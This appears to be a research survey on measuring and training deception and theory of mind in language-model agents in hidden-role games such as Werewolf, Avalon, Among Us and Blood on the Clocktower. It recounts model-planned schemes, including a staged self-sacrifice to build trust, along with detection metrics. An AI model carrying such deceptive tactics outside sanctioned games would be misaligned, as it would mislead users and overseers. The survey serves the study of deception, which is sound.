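# Training and Evaluating Deception and Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent AI Environments

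## What are these environments, and what do they ask of an AI agent?

A multi-agent environment is a game or simulated situation in which several AI agents act and each agent's result depends on what the others do. In the environments relevant to deception, some agents also have a reason to mislead the others. Most of these are hidden-role games, also known as social deduction games. The game secretly sorts the players into two teams. Members of the small hidden team try to pass for ordinary players, and the majority has to work out who they are. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes the majority as having the advantage in numbers and the hidden team as having the advantage in information.

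A computer runs the game and records everything, including secret roles and private messages, so researchers can look up who lied to whom and who believed the lie. The players are now mostly language models, so they lie and accuse each other in ordinary sentences. Researchers often use the games Werewolf and Avalon.

### A round of Werewolf

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves and know each other's roles. The other four, a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers, form the village. Every night the werewolves choose a player to kill, and the seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The witch has two single-use potions, one that saves the night's victim and one that kills. In the morning the game announces the deaths.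 Every living player then speaks once, in a fixed order, before they all vote simultaneously, and whoever gets the most votes dies. The village wins when no werewolf remains, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the rest. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) describes the software that runs this version. The software keeps a dead player's role secret, so the village does not immediately learn whether it executed a werewolf.

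Suppose Anna and Boris are the werewolves, Chen is the seer, Dalia is the witch, and Emil and Fatima are villagers. During the night, Anna and Boris use private messages to agree to kill Emil. Chen inspects Anna and learns she is a werewolf. Dalia doesn't use her potions, so Emil dies. Five players remain, two of them werewolves. If the village then executes someone who isn't a werewolf, only two other players will be left against the two werewolves, and the werewolves will win.

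Boris speaks first. He says he knows nothing but suspects Fatima. Both statements are lies, because he knows who the werewolves are. Chen speaks next. If he announces his inspection, he gives the village its only hard fact, but he also shows the werewolves whom to kill tonight. If he withholds it, he probably lives longer, but the others vote without that information. He decides to speak, and says that he is the seer and Anna is a werewolf. Anna replies that *she* is the seer, and that she inspected Chen and found a werewolf. Dalia discusses both claims but doesn't mention that she is the witch, because that would also help the werewolves. This hides her role from her own side too, though she isn't trying to deceive her own side.

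Fatima is certain only of her own innocence, but she can reason about the claims. A werewolf who claimed to be the seer before anyone else would have to expect the real seer to contradict him, so Chen's claim would have been risky to invent. Anna had little to lose, because Chen had already accused her. Fatima is inferring roles from what each speaker could expect the others to believe. Anna and Boris will vote for Chen, and Chen will vote for Anna, so Dalia and Fatima must both choose Anna. If either of them believes the wrong seer, Chen dies by three votes to two and the werewolves win on the first day.

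Villagers in Werewolf depend heavily on discussion. In the SocialGym study, He and colleagues replayed 270 games with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion phase, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The seer could still inspect players but couldn't share the results. The other villagers' voting accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. When the researchers let each agent reason privately instead of speaking, the werewolves still won 69% of the games. So the villagers did worse mostly because they couldn't exchange messages, not because they lost the chance to think before voting.

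Other research groups use different rules, which makes win rates hard to compare across studies. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) has seven players and adds a guard, who protects one player each night. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) replaces the witch with a doctor, who must choose whom to save without knowing the werewolves' target. The five-player game in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) includes a betrayer, who sides with the werewolf but looks like a villager when the seer inspects him, so even a truthful seer can mislead the village.

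### Avalon

In Avalon, no player is eliminated before the end. The good players try to complete three missions out of five, and the evil players, who know one another in the basic game, try to sabotage three. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) mostly used the five-player version, with three good players and two evil ones. A leader proposes a team of two or three, and everyone discusses it and votes to approve or reject it. Each member of an approved team then secretly plays a success or fail card. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either, and a single fail card makes the mission fail.

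In Avalon, one of the good players is Merlin, who knows from the start who is evil. He could end the game quickly by naming them, but if the good side completes its three missions, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer his side away from evil teammates while sounding like someone who is only guessing. The seer in Werewolf faces a milder form of this problem, since he can reveal what he knows once doing so helps his side more than his survival would.

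### The environment as a partially observable game

Game theorists call such a situation a partially observable stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set of states, where a state *s* contains everything true at one moment: roles, survivors, unused potions, the phase of the game;
- a set of actions for each agent *i*, which includes the messages it can send as well as moves and votes;
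- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions;
- an observation rule, which determines the part of the state that each agent gets to see, its private observation *oᵢ*;
- a payoff *rᵢ* for each agent.

Agent *i* has only its history *hᵢ*, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far, and never receives *s* itself. Its policy is a rule that turns this history into a probability for each possible action. After the speeches above, Fatima's history fits both a world in which Anna is a werewolf and one in which Chen is, while Boris's fits only one of them. He exploits this difference because of the payoffs in Werewolf, where teammates win or lose together and one side's win is the other's loss.

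In SocialGym, each message is public, visible to one team, or private to one agent. The program places it only in the inboxes of agents entitled to read it, and each agent receives only the contents of its own inbox on its turn. When the game ends, every agent receives a score based on the rules.

The definition does not require language. In Hidden Agenda, a game built by Kopparapu and colleagues, four crewmates collect fuel on a spaceship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Each agent sees a small patch of the map as an image, along with the crew's fuel progress and a table of votes. It can move, turn and vote, and the impostor can also fire the beam. The impostor has no way to tell a lie, but it can mislead the crew by acting like a crewmate until nobody is watching. Each member of the winning team receives a reward of +4 and each member of the losing team −4,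 with some smaller rewards during the game.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Here, deception means leading another agent to a false belief, through words or actions, in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. In the notation above, let *bⱼ(X)* be the probability that agent *j* assigns to a claim *X* given its history. Agent *i* deceives *j* about *X* if *X* is true, *i*'s action lowers *bⱼ(X)* enough that *j* takes *X* to be false, and *i*'s expected payoff rises as a result.

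Unlike deception, lying requires the speaker to assert something she has reason to think false, but it doesn't require anyone to believe her. Anna lies when she claims to be the seer, even if Fatima and Dalia see through the claim. An honest mistake is not a lie. In their training study, He and colleagues had a language model label the speeches in their games, with instructions that set out what each role knew. A villager who accused an innocent player had made an error, while a werewolf who did the same had framed someone.

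Agents can also mislead with true statements. An evil player in Avalon may play a success card on the first mission, then point out that the mission succeeded with him on the team. This is true, but it leads the others to trust him more than they should. Ellawela found agents using the first half of this tactic, passing early missions to build trust before sabotaging later ones. A lie detector that only compared statements with facts would miss this kind of deception.

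Withholding means not disclosing information one has. It can serve deception, as when a werewolf leaves out what happened during the night. It can also protect a secret from an opponent, as Merlin's silence does, or preserve an advantage in a negotiation. Whether withholding deceives anyone depends on what the others conclude from the silence. Openness is not always desirable in these games, since an agent playing Merlin would do badly if it told everyone everything.

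Many writers define deception as intentional. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, follow the developmental psychologists Wimmer and Perner, for whom a deceptive act shows that the deceiver has made another person's false belief part of a plan. This works reasonably well for a child hiding a toy, but it is hard to apply to a language model because a game log can't show whether the model planned anything. In one game in He and colleagues' training study, a hidden player repeated an innocent player's accusation almost word for word, and the group voted out another innocent player. The copying may have been a strategy or a habit that training had strengthened. Under a definition based on effects, it counts as deception in either case if it led the other players to a false belief, because it also helped the copier win.

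This definition includes accidents that happen to benefit the speaker, and it still requires some way to find out what the *deceived* agent believes. Votes and direct questions are a usable but imperfect way to do that, and they reveal much less about the deceiver's intentions.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others know, believe and want. The classic test is the false-belief task, which Keller and Eisenmann trace to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 work with children. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else then moves the object, and an experimenter asks the child where the first person will look for it. The child passes by naming the original place, which requires separating what that person believes from what the child knows.

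First-order theory of mind means tracking what someone else believes, as in "she believes the object is still there". In Werewolf, Anna uses it when she recognises that Fatima does not yet know which seer is real. Second-order theory of mind means tracking what someone believes about another person's beliefs, as in "she believes that he believes X". In Avalon, Merlin needs it because he must track whether the Assassin believes that Merlin knows who is evil. If he considers only what his teammates believe, he will help them efficiently but reveal his role to the Assassin.

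### Language-model agents and how they learn

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. On each turn, SocialGym sends the model a prompt with the rules, its goal, any secret information for its role, the messages it may see and the actions it can take. The model replies with an action in a fixed format, the program carries it out, and the loop repeats. If the program cannot parse a reply, it treats the reply as doing nothing. The model has no memory of earlier games unless the prompt includes information about them. Ellawela had each agent write notes after a game, then included its last three self-assessments and its observations about the other players in the prompts for the next game.

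Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example responses, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. For their training study, He and colleagues collected 292 games won by three stronger models and trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, on the winners' turns. A model trained this way learns the required format and a style of play. It also learns blunders, because the examples include the winning team's bad moves.

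Reinforcement learning uses no examples. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. An outcome reward depends only on who won, though designers can also reward particular steps along the way. In the same training study, the model played each starting position eight times, and its turns in each game became more or less likely depending on how that game's result compared with the other seven. This comparison removes some of the luck of the deal, but it does not show which sentence led to a win. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) points out that the final result mixes role inference, communication, vote coordination and the other agents' responses into one sparse signal.

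In self-play, a model learns by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. A single policy plays both the werewolves and the villagers, so it practises deceiving and detecting deception together. Its opponents improve as it does, so nobody has to supply a strong rival. But because the model only plays against itself, the lies it learns may not work on other players. Kopparapu and colleagues used a related setup for Hidden Agenda, in which five separate networks learned together, each always in the same role.

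### From a party game to language models

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, created Mafia in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin gave it its werewolf theme in 1997. Early theoretical work mostly left out the conversation. In 2006 the computer scientists Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved that, in a game without detectives, perfect players on either side can do no better than a randomised strategy. Learning agents played such games before they could converse. In 2022 Kopparapu and colleagues trained small networks on Hidden Agenda for a billion time steps per run, using extra training signals based on the players' true roles. The impostor came to dominate in five of ten runs, while the crewmates won by voting it out in three and mainly by finishing their task in two. Without the extra signals, the impostor came to dominate in all ten. Agents began to converse in 2023.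 Deep Wolf, the agent in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, was a language model fine-tuned to play in written dialogue. By that autumn *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* had tested large general-purpose models on Werewolf, and *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* had added reinforcement learning.

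### Why games, and what they leave out

The strongest reason to use games is that they record what each player knew. In everyday conversation it is often impossible to establish whether a speaker believed what he said, but a Werewolf log contains each player's role and everything that player had seen. Ellawela makes the same case for Avalon, where known roles let researchers measure exactly how well agents detect deceivers. Scoring is also automatic. For open-ended conversation, researchers often have another language model grade the transcript, and He and colleagues object in the SocialGym paper that such judges are costly and favour certain positions, longer answers and their own output. A rule that determines the winner has none of these biases, and researchers can turn the results into a reward or into an Elo rating, a score for playing strength. Finally, no person loses money or gets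 hurt when one agent persuades another that it is the seer.

But players are allowed to deceive in a game. SocialGym's prompt first tells the model to imagine it is playing a game, and the rules make clear that some players win by hiding who they are. A judge model scored the transcripts for violations of social rules and found almost none, because deception within the game did not count as a violation. An agent's lies as a werewolf are therefore evidence that it can deceive when a role calls for it, but only weak evidence about whether it would deceive a customer who expects the truth.

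The players' situation is also artificial in other ways. They know that some players are liars and usually how many, while people reading their email don't know how many of the senders are lying. Most games end with the last vote, so a liar never has to face the same people again; Ellawela's repeated games are an exception. He, Zhou and Sap acknowledge that settling a disagreement or building trust over a long period has no clear winner and can't be measured with a single score. Neither their study nor the later training study included human players, so both measure how models do against other models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

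## How can deception be measured in a game?

Most studies start with who won, because the game's log always records it. But a hidden player can win without deceiving anyone, for instance because the majority voted carelessly, or lose despite fooling several people. Researchers therefore add more direct measures, such as checking whether statements were false or asking players what they believe before and after a discussion. These measures require more information about the players and can also be misleading.

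### Win rates

The simplest measure is the share of games that a model wins on the hidden side. Besides deception, this share reflects everything else that helps a player win, including well-chosen kills, coordinated votes and weak opponents. It also means little without a baseline, because the rules alone can heavily favour one side.

Take six players again, two werewolves and four villagers, but without a seer or a witch. The werewolves kill a villager on the first night, which leaves three villagers and two werewolves. Suppose that each day's execution then falls on a living player at random. If it hits a villager, the werewolves equal the villagers in number and win. So the village has to hit a werewolf, with probability 2/5. The surviving werewolf kills again, leaving two villagers and one werewolf, and the village has to be lucky a second time, with probability 1/3:

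P(village wins) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 ≈ 13%

Under these rules, the werewolves win 87% of games without speaking, so a model that won 80% of its games as a werewolf would be doing worse than chance, even though its win rate would look impressive.

The baseline also depends on how random voting is defined. Suppose each villager votes at random for another player, the werewolves agree to vote for the same villager, and a lottery breaks ties. The chance of executing a werewolf on the first day falls from 2/5 to 9/64, and the village wins 3/64 of the games, about 5%, even though the werewolves haven't deceived anyone. When special roles make the baseline hard to calculate, researchers can replay games without discussion, as He and colleagues did, and use the result instead.

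Such a comparison helps interpret a result from *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered agents in four games. One game, Secret Mafia, is a six-player relative of Werewolf with two mafia members. One team reported that its agents won 88% to 96% of their games as mafia, not far above the 87% from random executions. Secret Mafia has a doctor and a detective, so its true baseline is probably somewhat different, but the team's win rate is still much less impressive than it looks.

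The number of hidden players matters just as much. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested 21 models in 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us. In this game, crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while impostors kill them, and everyone meets to discuss and vote when someone finds a body or calls an emergency. With four crewmates and one impostor, the impostor won 6.5% of the games in which a model played against copies of itself. With a second impostor, the impostors won 54.4%.

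Self-play can also make impostor win rates misleading. The two sides' win rates add up to 100%, so a model that is bad at finding impostors will appear to be good at being one. In Mirakhor's self-play games, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest win rate as impostor, 60%, and the lowest score for identifying impostors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best at identifying them but won only 13% of its games as impostor. Comparing the two models as deceivers would require testing them against the same crewmates.

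### Elo and other ratings

A rating takes the strength of the opponents into account. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected score of player 1 against player 2 is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are their ratings. After the game, player 1's rating becomes

R₁′ = R₁ + K(S₁ − E₁)

where S₁ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 1500. With K = 20, she gains about 7 points if she wins and loses about 13 if she doesn't. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1600 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1600 on another.

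Hidden-role games need at least one rating per side. Mirakhor had pairs of different models play each other with each model taking each side, and in 26 of 37 pairs the crewmates' side won regardless of which model played it. A single rating per model can't represent this, so the thesis rates each model separately in each role, using log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its win rate in that role. This puts win rates on an Elo-like scale but doesn't correct for which opponents each model faced. For comparison, Mirakhor also fitted two systems that do: Bradley–Terry, a statistical model of pairwise contests, and TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

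*MINDGAMES* shows that a rating system cannot make up for flawed games. In the final stage, 444 of the 882 games of Secret Mafia (about 50%) contained at least one error, such as an illegal move or an attempt to protect a dead player. The top-rated agent among the small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended the game by forfeit. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings by making valid moves while its opponents failed to.

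Error rates were different in the competition's other games. Errors occurred in 8.5% of games of Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly distribute troops over several battlefields, and in 38.6% of games of Codenames, a word-association game for teams. A three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because its software replaced every invalid move with cooperation. As a rule of thumb, the organisers propose that a leaderboard measures robustness to other agents' failures more than strategic skill when more than roughly 30% of games contain an error and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length.

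In Secret Mafia, even the choice of score affected how models ranked. Small models had positive TrueSkill ratings with total rewards near zero, while larger models in a separate division had higher rewards but lower ratings. The organisers have since released a fixed set of reliable opponents. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against them, spread evenly across seats and proportionally across roles. This removes much of the noise from forfeits, but the result still measures winning.

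Another way to make win rates more informative is to shrink the game until each role depends mainly on one skill. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) does this with Mini-Mafia, which has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three remaining players then have a single discussion and vote. The mafioso has to deceive, the villager has to detect the deception, and the detective has to disclose what he knows convincingly. If the mafioso and the detective vote for each other, the villager's vote decides the game, so a villager who voted at random would give each side a 50% win rate.

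Researchers can attribute a change in the win rate to one role by changing the model in that role and keeping the other two fixed. The mafioso's score still depends on how gullible this particular villager is and how well the detective argues. The game is also too short to include slower forms of deception, such as building trust before a betrayal.

### Checking statements against what the speaker knew

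Researchers can compare a statement with the speaker's information because the log contains everything each player has seen. In the notation of the previous section, agent *i* lies about *X* if it asserts *X* even though its history should make *bᵢ(X)* low.

Language models complicate this because they lose track of what they did earlier in the game. In Among Us, Mirakhor found agents claiming to have been in rooms they had never entered. The hallucination rate was 64.5% when agents kept their memories as free text, slightly worse than the 59.8% without any memory. A structured memory, with fixed fields for rooms visited, players seen and crimes witnessed, cut the rate to 7.8%. A simple fact-checker would have counted all these false claims as lies, even those from crewmates who had no reason to lie.

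Mirakhor also scores how well a player's account of its movements matches the record. If *C* is the set of rooms the player claims to have visited and *T* the set it really visited, the score, called alibi grounding, is the number of rooms in both sets divided by the number in either:

A = |C ∩ T| / |C ∪ T|

Suppose an impostor visits Admin, Storage and Electrical, murders someone in Electrical, and mentions only Admin and Storage. The impostor scores 2/3, while an honest crewmate who visits five rooms and mentions two of them scores 2/5. The impostor's account looks better grounded, even though it leaves out the room where the murder happened. In self-play, the models' average scores as crewmates were only between 0.48 and 0.65, probably more because they left rooms out than because they lied. A score like this can therefore identify invented alibis, but it can't distinguish an impostor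 who is hiding a room from a crewmate who gave a short answer.

### Comparing private reasoning with public speech

A false statement or a misleading silence does not by itself show that the speaker planned to deceive. Many agents write out their reasoning before they speak, and this text can provide evidence of intent. If an impostor writes privately that it killed someone in Electrical and will therefore claim to have been in Admin, and then makes that claim to the group, the false claim is hard to explain as a memory error.

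Researchers can compare an agent's private reasoning with its public messages only if the software keeps the two apart. This separation also protects players' secrets. In Secret Mafia, some agents included their reasoning in their public messages and gave away their own teammates. Several teams in *MINDGAMES* fixed this by having the model write a private block, which a program removed before sending the rest to the other players.

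A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of the computation behind its answer, so an innocent-looking plan does not rule out deception. A deceptive plan can also come partly from the game's set-up. In Mirakhor's benchmark, the software chose a false alibi for the impostor after each kill and offered it three kinds of lie: a safe alibi, an accusation against a crewmate, or a false story about where the victim was last seen. An impostor's reasoning about which lie to use therefore partly reflects the options it was given. The supplied alibi and options, together with a filter that rejected unusable statements, were meant to stop impostors from simply confessing. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements in meetings contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it.

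Researchers can also estimate a model's beliefs without relying on what it writes. For open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, Mirakhor asked "Is this the impostor?" about each player and measured the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives an estimate of the model's belief. This could help because an impostor might keep up its cover story when asked for an opinion, while these probabilities still reflect its actual belief. Among crewmates, who have no reason to pretend, the estimates correlated only modestly with the probabilities the same models stated in words (*r* = 0.34, over 78,838 pairs of predictions). Mirakhor describes the gap between the two in a single prediction as small, with the stated probabilities more confident on average. Because the two estimates differ even in honest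 players, a small gap in an impostor is only weak evidence of pretence.

### Changes in beliefs and votes

Since deception depends on what the listeners come to believe, the most direct measure looks at them. Mirakhor asked every living player twice per meeting, before anyone spoke and just before the vote, how probable it was that each other player was an impostor and how it intended to vote. The thesis derives eight measures from these answers and the game's records:

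- detection accuracy: how close a player's beliefs are to the true roles;
- deceptive efficacy: how far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting;
- social influence: how much the voting intentions of everyone else change;
- belief volatility: how much one listener's suspicions change;
- consensus: how far teammates agree on whom to vote for;
- alibi grounding, the comparison of claimed and visited rooms;
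- coordination: whether teammates spread over the map and tell matching stories;
- objective viability: a combined score for surviving and for making progress, which for an impostor means killing crewmates.

For an impostor *i*, deceptive efficacy is the average over the crewmates *j* of

*bⱼ*(*i* is an impostor) before the meeting − *bⱼ*(*i* is an impostor) after it

If crewmates' suspicion of the impostor falls from 40% to 25% during the discussion, the score is +0.15. In self-play, all 21 models had negative averages, from −0.005 to −0.167, which means that crewmates suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before. Impostors still won about 26% of these games. In games between different models, the crewmate rating correlated strongly with detection (*r* = +0.81), but the impostor rating correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (*r* = +0.22) and more strongly with objective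 viability (*r* = +0.47). Mirakhor concludes that high win rates can hide a lack of deception, because impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive.

An impostor can win without changing anyone's mind by avoiding everyone until time runs out. But the numbers are less conclusive than the thesis suggests, mainly because zero is the wrong baseline for deceptive efficacy. In a meeting the crewmates pool what they have seen, and if they reason well, this will on average raise their suspicion of the real impostor whatever the impostor says. Suppose suspicion would have risen by 30 percentage points if the impostor had stayed silent, but rose by only 5 after a lie. The lie worked, but the score would still be −0.05. Mirakhor's software also compared players' claims with its records and marked contradictions as detected lies in the listeners' prompts, which made deception harder than it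 would be in an ordinary game.

The correlations are fragile too. With 20 models, a correlation of +0.22 is statistically compatible with values from about −0.25 to +0.60. The thesis describes the relation between impostors' win rates and deceptive efficacy in self-play as essentially flat, but its table gives a correlation of +0.65. The crewmates' correlation also weakens, from +0.81 to +0.44 with Bradley–Terry ratings and +0.48 with TrueSkill. The results still support a narrower finding, that none of the three rating systems is a good indicator of how an impostor changed the crewmates' suspicions in these games.

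Detection scores need a baseline as well. Mirakhor takes the squared difference between each stated probability and the truth (1 for an impostor, 0 for a crewmate), averages these, and subtracts the result from 1. A crewmate who has learned nothing can use the known number of impostors to give every other player the same probability. With two impostors among five other players, that probability is 0.4, and the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The table compares the score from this guess, calculated from the numbers at the start of a game, with Mirakhor's reported averages for self-play.

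| Crewmates and impostors | Impostors' win rate | Rise in suspicion during meetings | Average detection score | Score of the uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5% | 0.090 | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 and 1 | 7.7% | 0.109 | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 54.4% | 0.059 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 and 2 | 34.8% | 0.053 | 0.776 | 0.778 |

The models detect impostors better than guessing would when there is one impostor, but not when there are two, so the thesis goes too far in describing detection as solved. Another possible explanation for the impostors' success in the two-impostor games is that the crewmates had little idea who the impostors were.

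These measures assume that players report their beliefs accurately. One test of this is calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the players to whom it assigns a 70% chance of being an impostor are impostors. In games between different models, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was below 0.02. But only 2% to 6% of the predictions in that comparison concerned a real impostor, even though one in four of a crewmate's companions in a five-player game is an impostor. Small gaps are easy to achieve when nearly every correct answer is "no". In self-play, where 20% to 37% of the predictions concerned impostors, the gap was 0.05 to 0.11 for stated probabilities and 0.22 to 0.42 for yes-or-no estimates. Mirakhor attributes the larger gaps to smaller samples, but each model still made thousands of predictions, too many for sampling noise to explain gaps of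 0.2 or more.

Finally, measuring deception requires knowing what caused a change in belief. The social influence score compares the group's voting intentions before and after a meeting, leaving out only the speaker's own vote, so everyone gets a similar score whether they persuaded the group or said nothing useful. Asking for beliefs after every message would help, though replaying the same moment with one message removed would help more, because it would show what the listeners would have believed without it. Both methods take a lot of computation, but they matter when developers use belief changes as a training reward, because an agent could otherwise be rewarded for someone else's argument.

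### Comparison with strong human players

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model plays well by human standards, which none of the measures above does. It uses more than 100 hours of a Chinese television programme in which experienced players play Werewolf. At decisive moments of a game, the model receives the public information available to the best player on the winning side and must pick that player's strategy from nine options. In one question, the speaker is a werewolf with a special power, and the right answer is to hint that a fellow werewolf should sacrifice himself to end the day, while pointing out the two most dangerous opponents. In other tasks, the model has to vote and identify the opposing team.

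On the multiple-choice questions, where random choice would give 11%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 72%, GPT-5 scored 60%, and eight of the 15 models scored below 50%. Most models scored higher on choosing a persuasive statement than on reasoning about deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% and 70% on these tasks, respectively.

This test gives credit for a good decision even if teammates would have lost the game anyway. But it treats one successful player's choice as the correct one, when another might have worked as well or better. It also tests whether a model can recognise a good lie among nine options, which is easier than inventing one and defending it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but it had also generated the questions and the wrong answers, which human annotators then checked. That may have given it an advantage, so its lead of more than ten points over the next model is hard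 to interpret.

### Language models as judges

Much of what players say cannot be checked by a simple program. "I have a bad feeling about Chen" may be a sincere impression or the start of a plot. Researchers therefore often give a transcript to another language model and ask it to label lies, accusations or attempts at manipulation. He and colleagues criticise such judges for favouring longer answers and their own output. The judges can also attribute a remark to the wrong player or cite evidence that isn't in the transcript. If they are given the secret roles, they may treat a werewolf's harmless remarks as signs of guilt.

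When lies are rare, even a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count of lies. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 messages contain a lie, and the judge catches 90% of the lies but wrongly flags 5% of the honest messages. It flags 45 lies and about 48 honest messages, so more than half of the flagged messages are honest. Counting every flagged message as a lie would give almost twice the true number.

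A useful safeguard is to require the judge to quote the exact words that support each label. A program then searches the labelled player's messages for the quotation and discards the label if it isn't there. This check takes little computation and removes invented evidence and most mix-ups between speakers. It doesn't show that the judge interpreted the words correctly, so people still need to label a sample independently and compare their labels with the judge's. Requiring quotations also biases the count towards outright lies, because deception by omission leaves nothing to quote.

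## How well do current models deceive, and hold up against deceivers?

The most recent evidence comes from a podcast host's hobby project. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf, between leading language models. The games show that the newest models can plan a deception together, carry it out over several in-game days and fool another strong model, but not how reliably they do this or whether it would work on people.

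### Blood on the Clocktower

Every player has a role with a special power. The Demon and its minions form the evil team and know one another from the start. The players vote on an execution each day, and the Demon secretly kills someone each night. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good team first. Good players' powers give them clues, but some of the clues are misleading, either because evil players interfere or because of the rules themselves.

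In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win about 92% of the games between them. These rankings date from early November. By November 19, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's AI newsletter.

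In one game, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was called Harper, and one of the minions, Alex, had the role of Baron. Their scheme went as follows:

1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives a clue about who the evil players might be.
2. Alex, whose power didn't require him to stay alive, privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He called himself "expendable" and pointed out that an Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of an executed player, might then back Harper up.
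3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. The real Undertaker learned that Alex had been the Baron and announced that Harper's information was genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing good players at night until evil won.

The Undertaker's report about Alex was true. The good players went wrong in what they concluded from it about Harper. Suppose they initially see a 30% chance that Harper is evil. They expect a real Investigator's accusation to be right half the time, and an evil player to accuse a teammate only 5% of the time. After the Undertaker's report, the chance that Harper is evil becomes

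0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 4%

If they instead expected evil players to accuse a teammate half the time, the report would give them no evidence about Harper, and the figure would stay at 30%. So the sacrifice works best on opponents who think evil players rarely accuse teammates.

Patel describes another scheme from a game in which Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had identified the Demon, but their team included a Saint, whose execution would make evil win immediately. One minion could become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined the calls to execute the Demon but proposed that if the game continued afterwards, the village should execute the supposed Saint next, because he must have been lying. She knew that the game would continue, since she would take over as Demon. The Saint accepted the deal. Her private reasoning shows that she had noticed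 what her power made possible, which makes it hard to explain the scheme as a lucky mistake.

Patel picked these games because they impressed him, and two games out of 386 can't show how often such schemes succeed. He also says the games reveal limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. All the results come from one person's software, with no human players, and haven't been peer reviewed. Patel takes the 430-point gap as evidence that models have become better at coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning, but a rating can't separate these skills or show how much of Astra's lead comes from lying well and how much from catching liars.

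Clocktower Radio, another public ranking for the same game, reports results for good and evil separately. Its matches are mirrored games between two models. In a version from May 2026, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost identical ratings, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and only 58% as evil. The ratings had margins of error of about 100 points after 26 to 34 matches per model. With margins that wide, a gap of 430 points would still be clear, but much of the order among closely ranked models would not.

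### Werewolf in Kaggle's Game Arena

Game Arena is a public site where AI models play games against each other. Google DeepMind set it up with Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, and they added Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives two reasons for adding the game. It exercises skills that AI assistants will need at work, such as communicating, negotiating and handling ambiguity, and it lets researchers study deception without real-world stakes. Models play both villagers and werewolves, so the benchmark can test whether a model detects manipulation and how well it manipulates others. *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (Kaggle, 2026) puts more emphasis on the first reason and presents the game as preparation for businesses that want several agents to work together.

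The leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of Elo. Such ratings address a weakness of average results, which depend on which models take part. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins half of its games against the other two. If someone then enters an exact copy of C, A wins only one of its three match-ups and B wins two of three, even though neither has changed. An equilibrium rating scores each model against a mix of models that nobody could improve on by switching to a different one. In this example, the mix gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a third to the two copies of C together, so all of them still get the same rating. This correction matters for Werewolf because one model's lies may work on some opponents but not on others.

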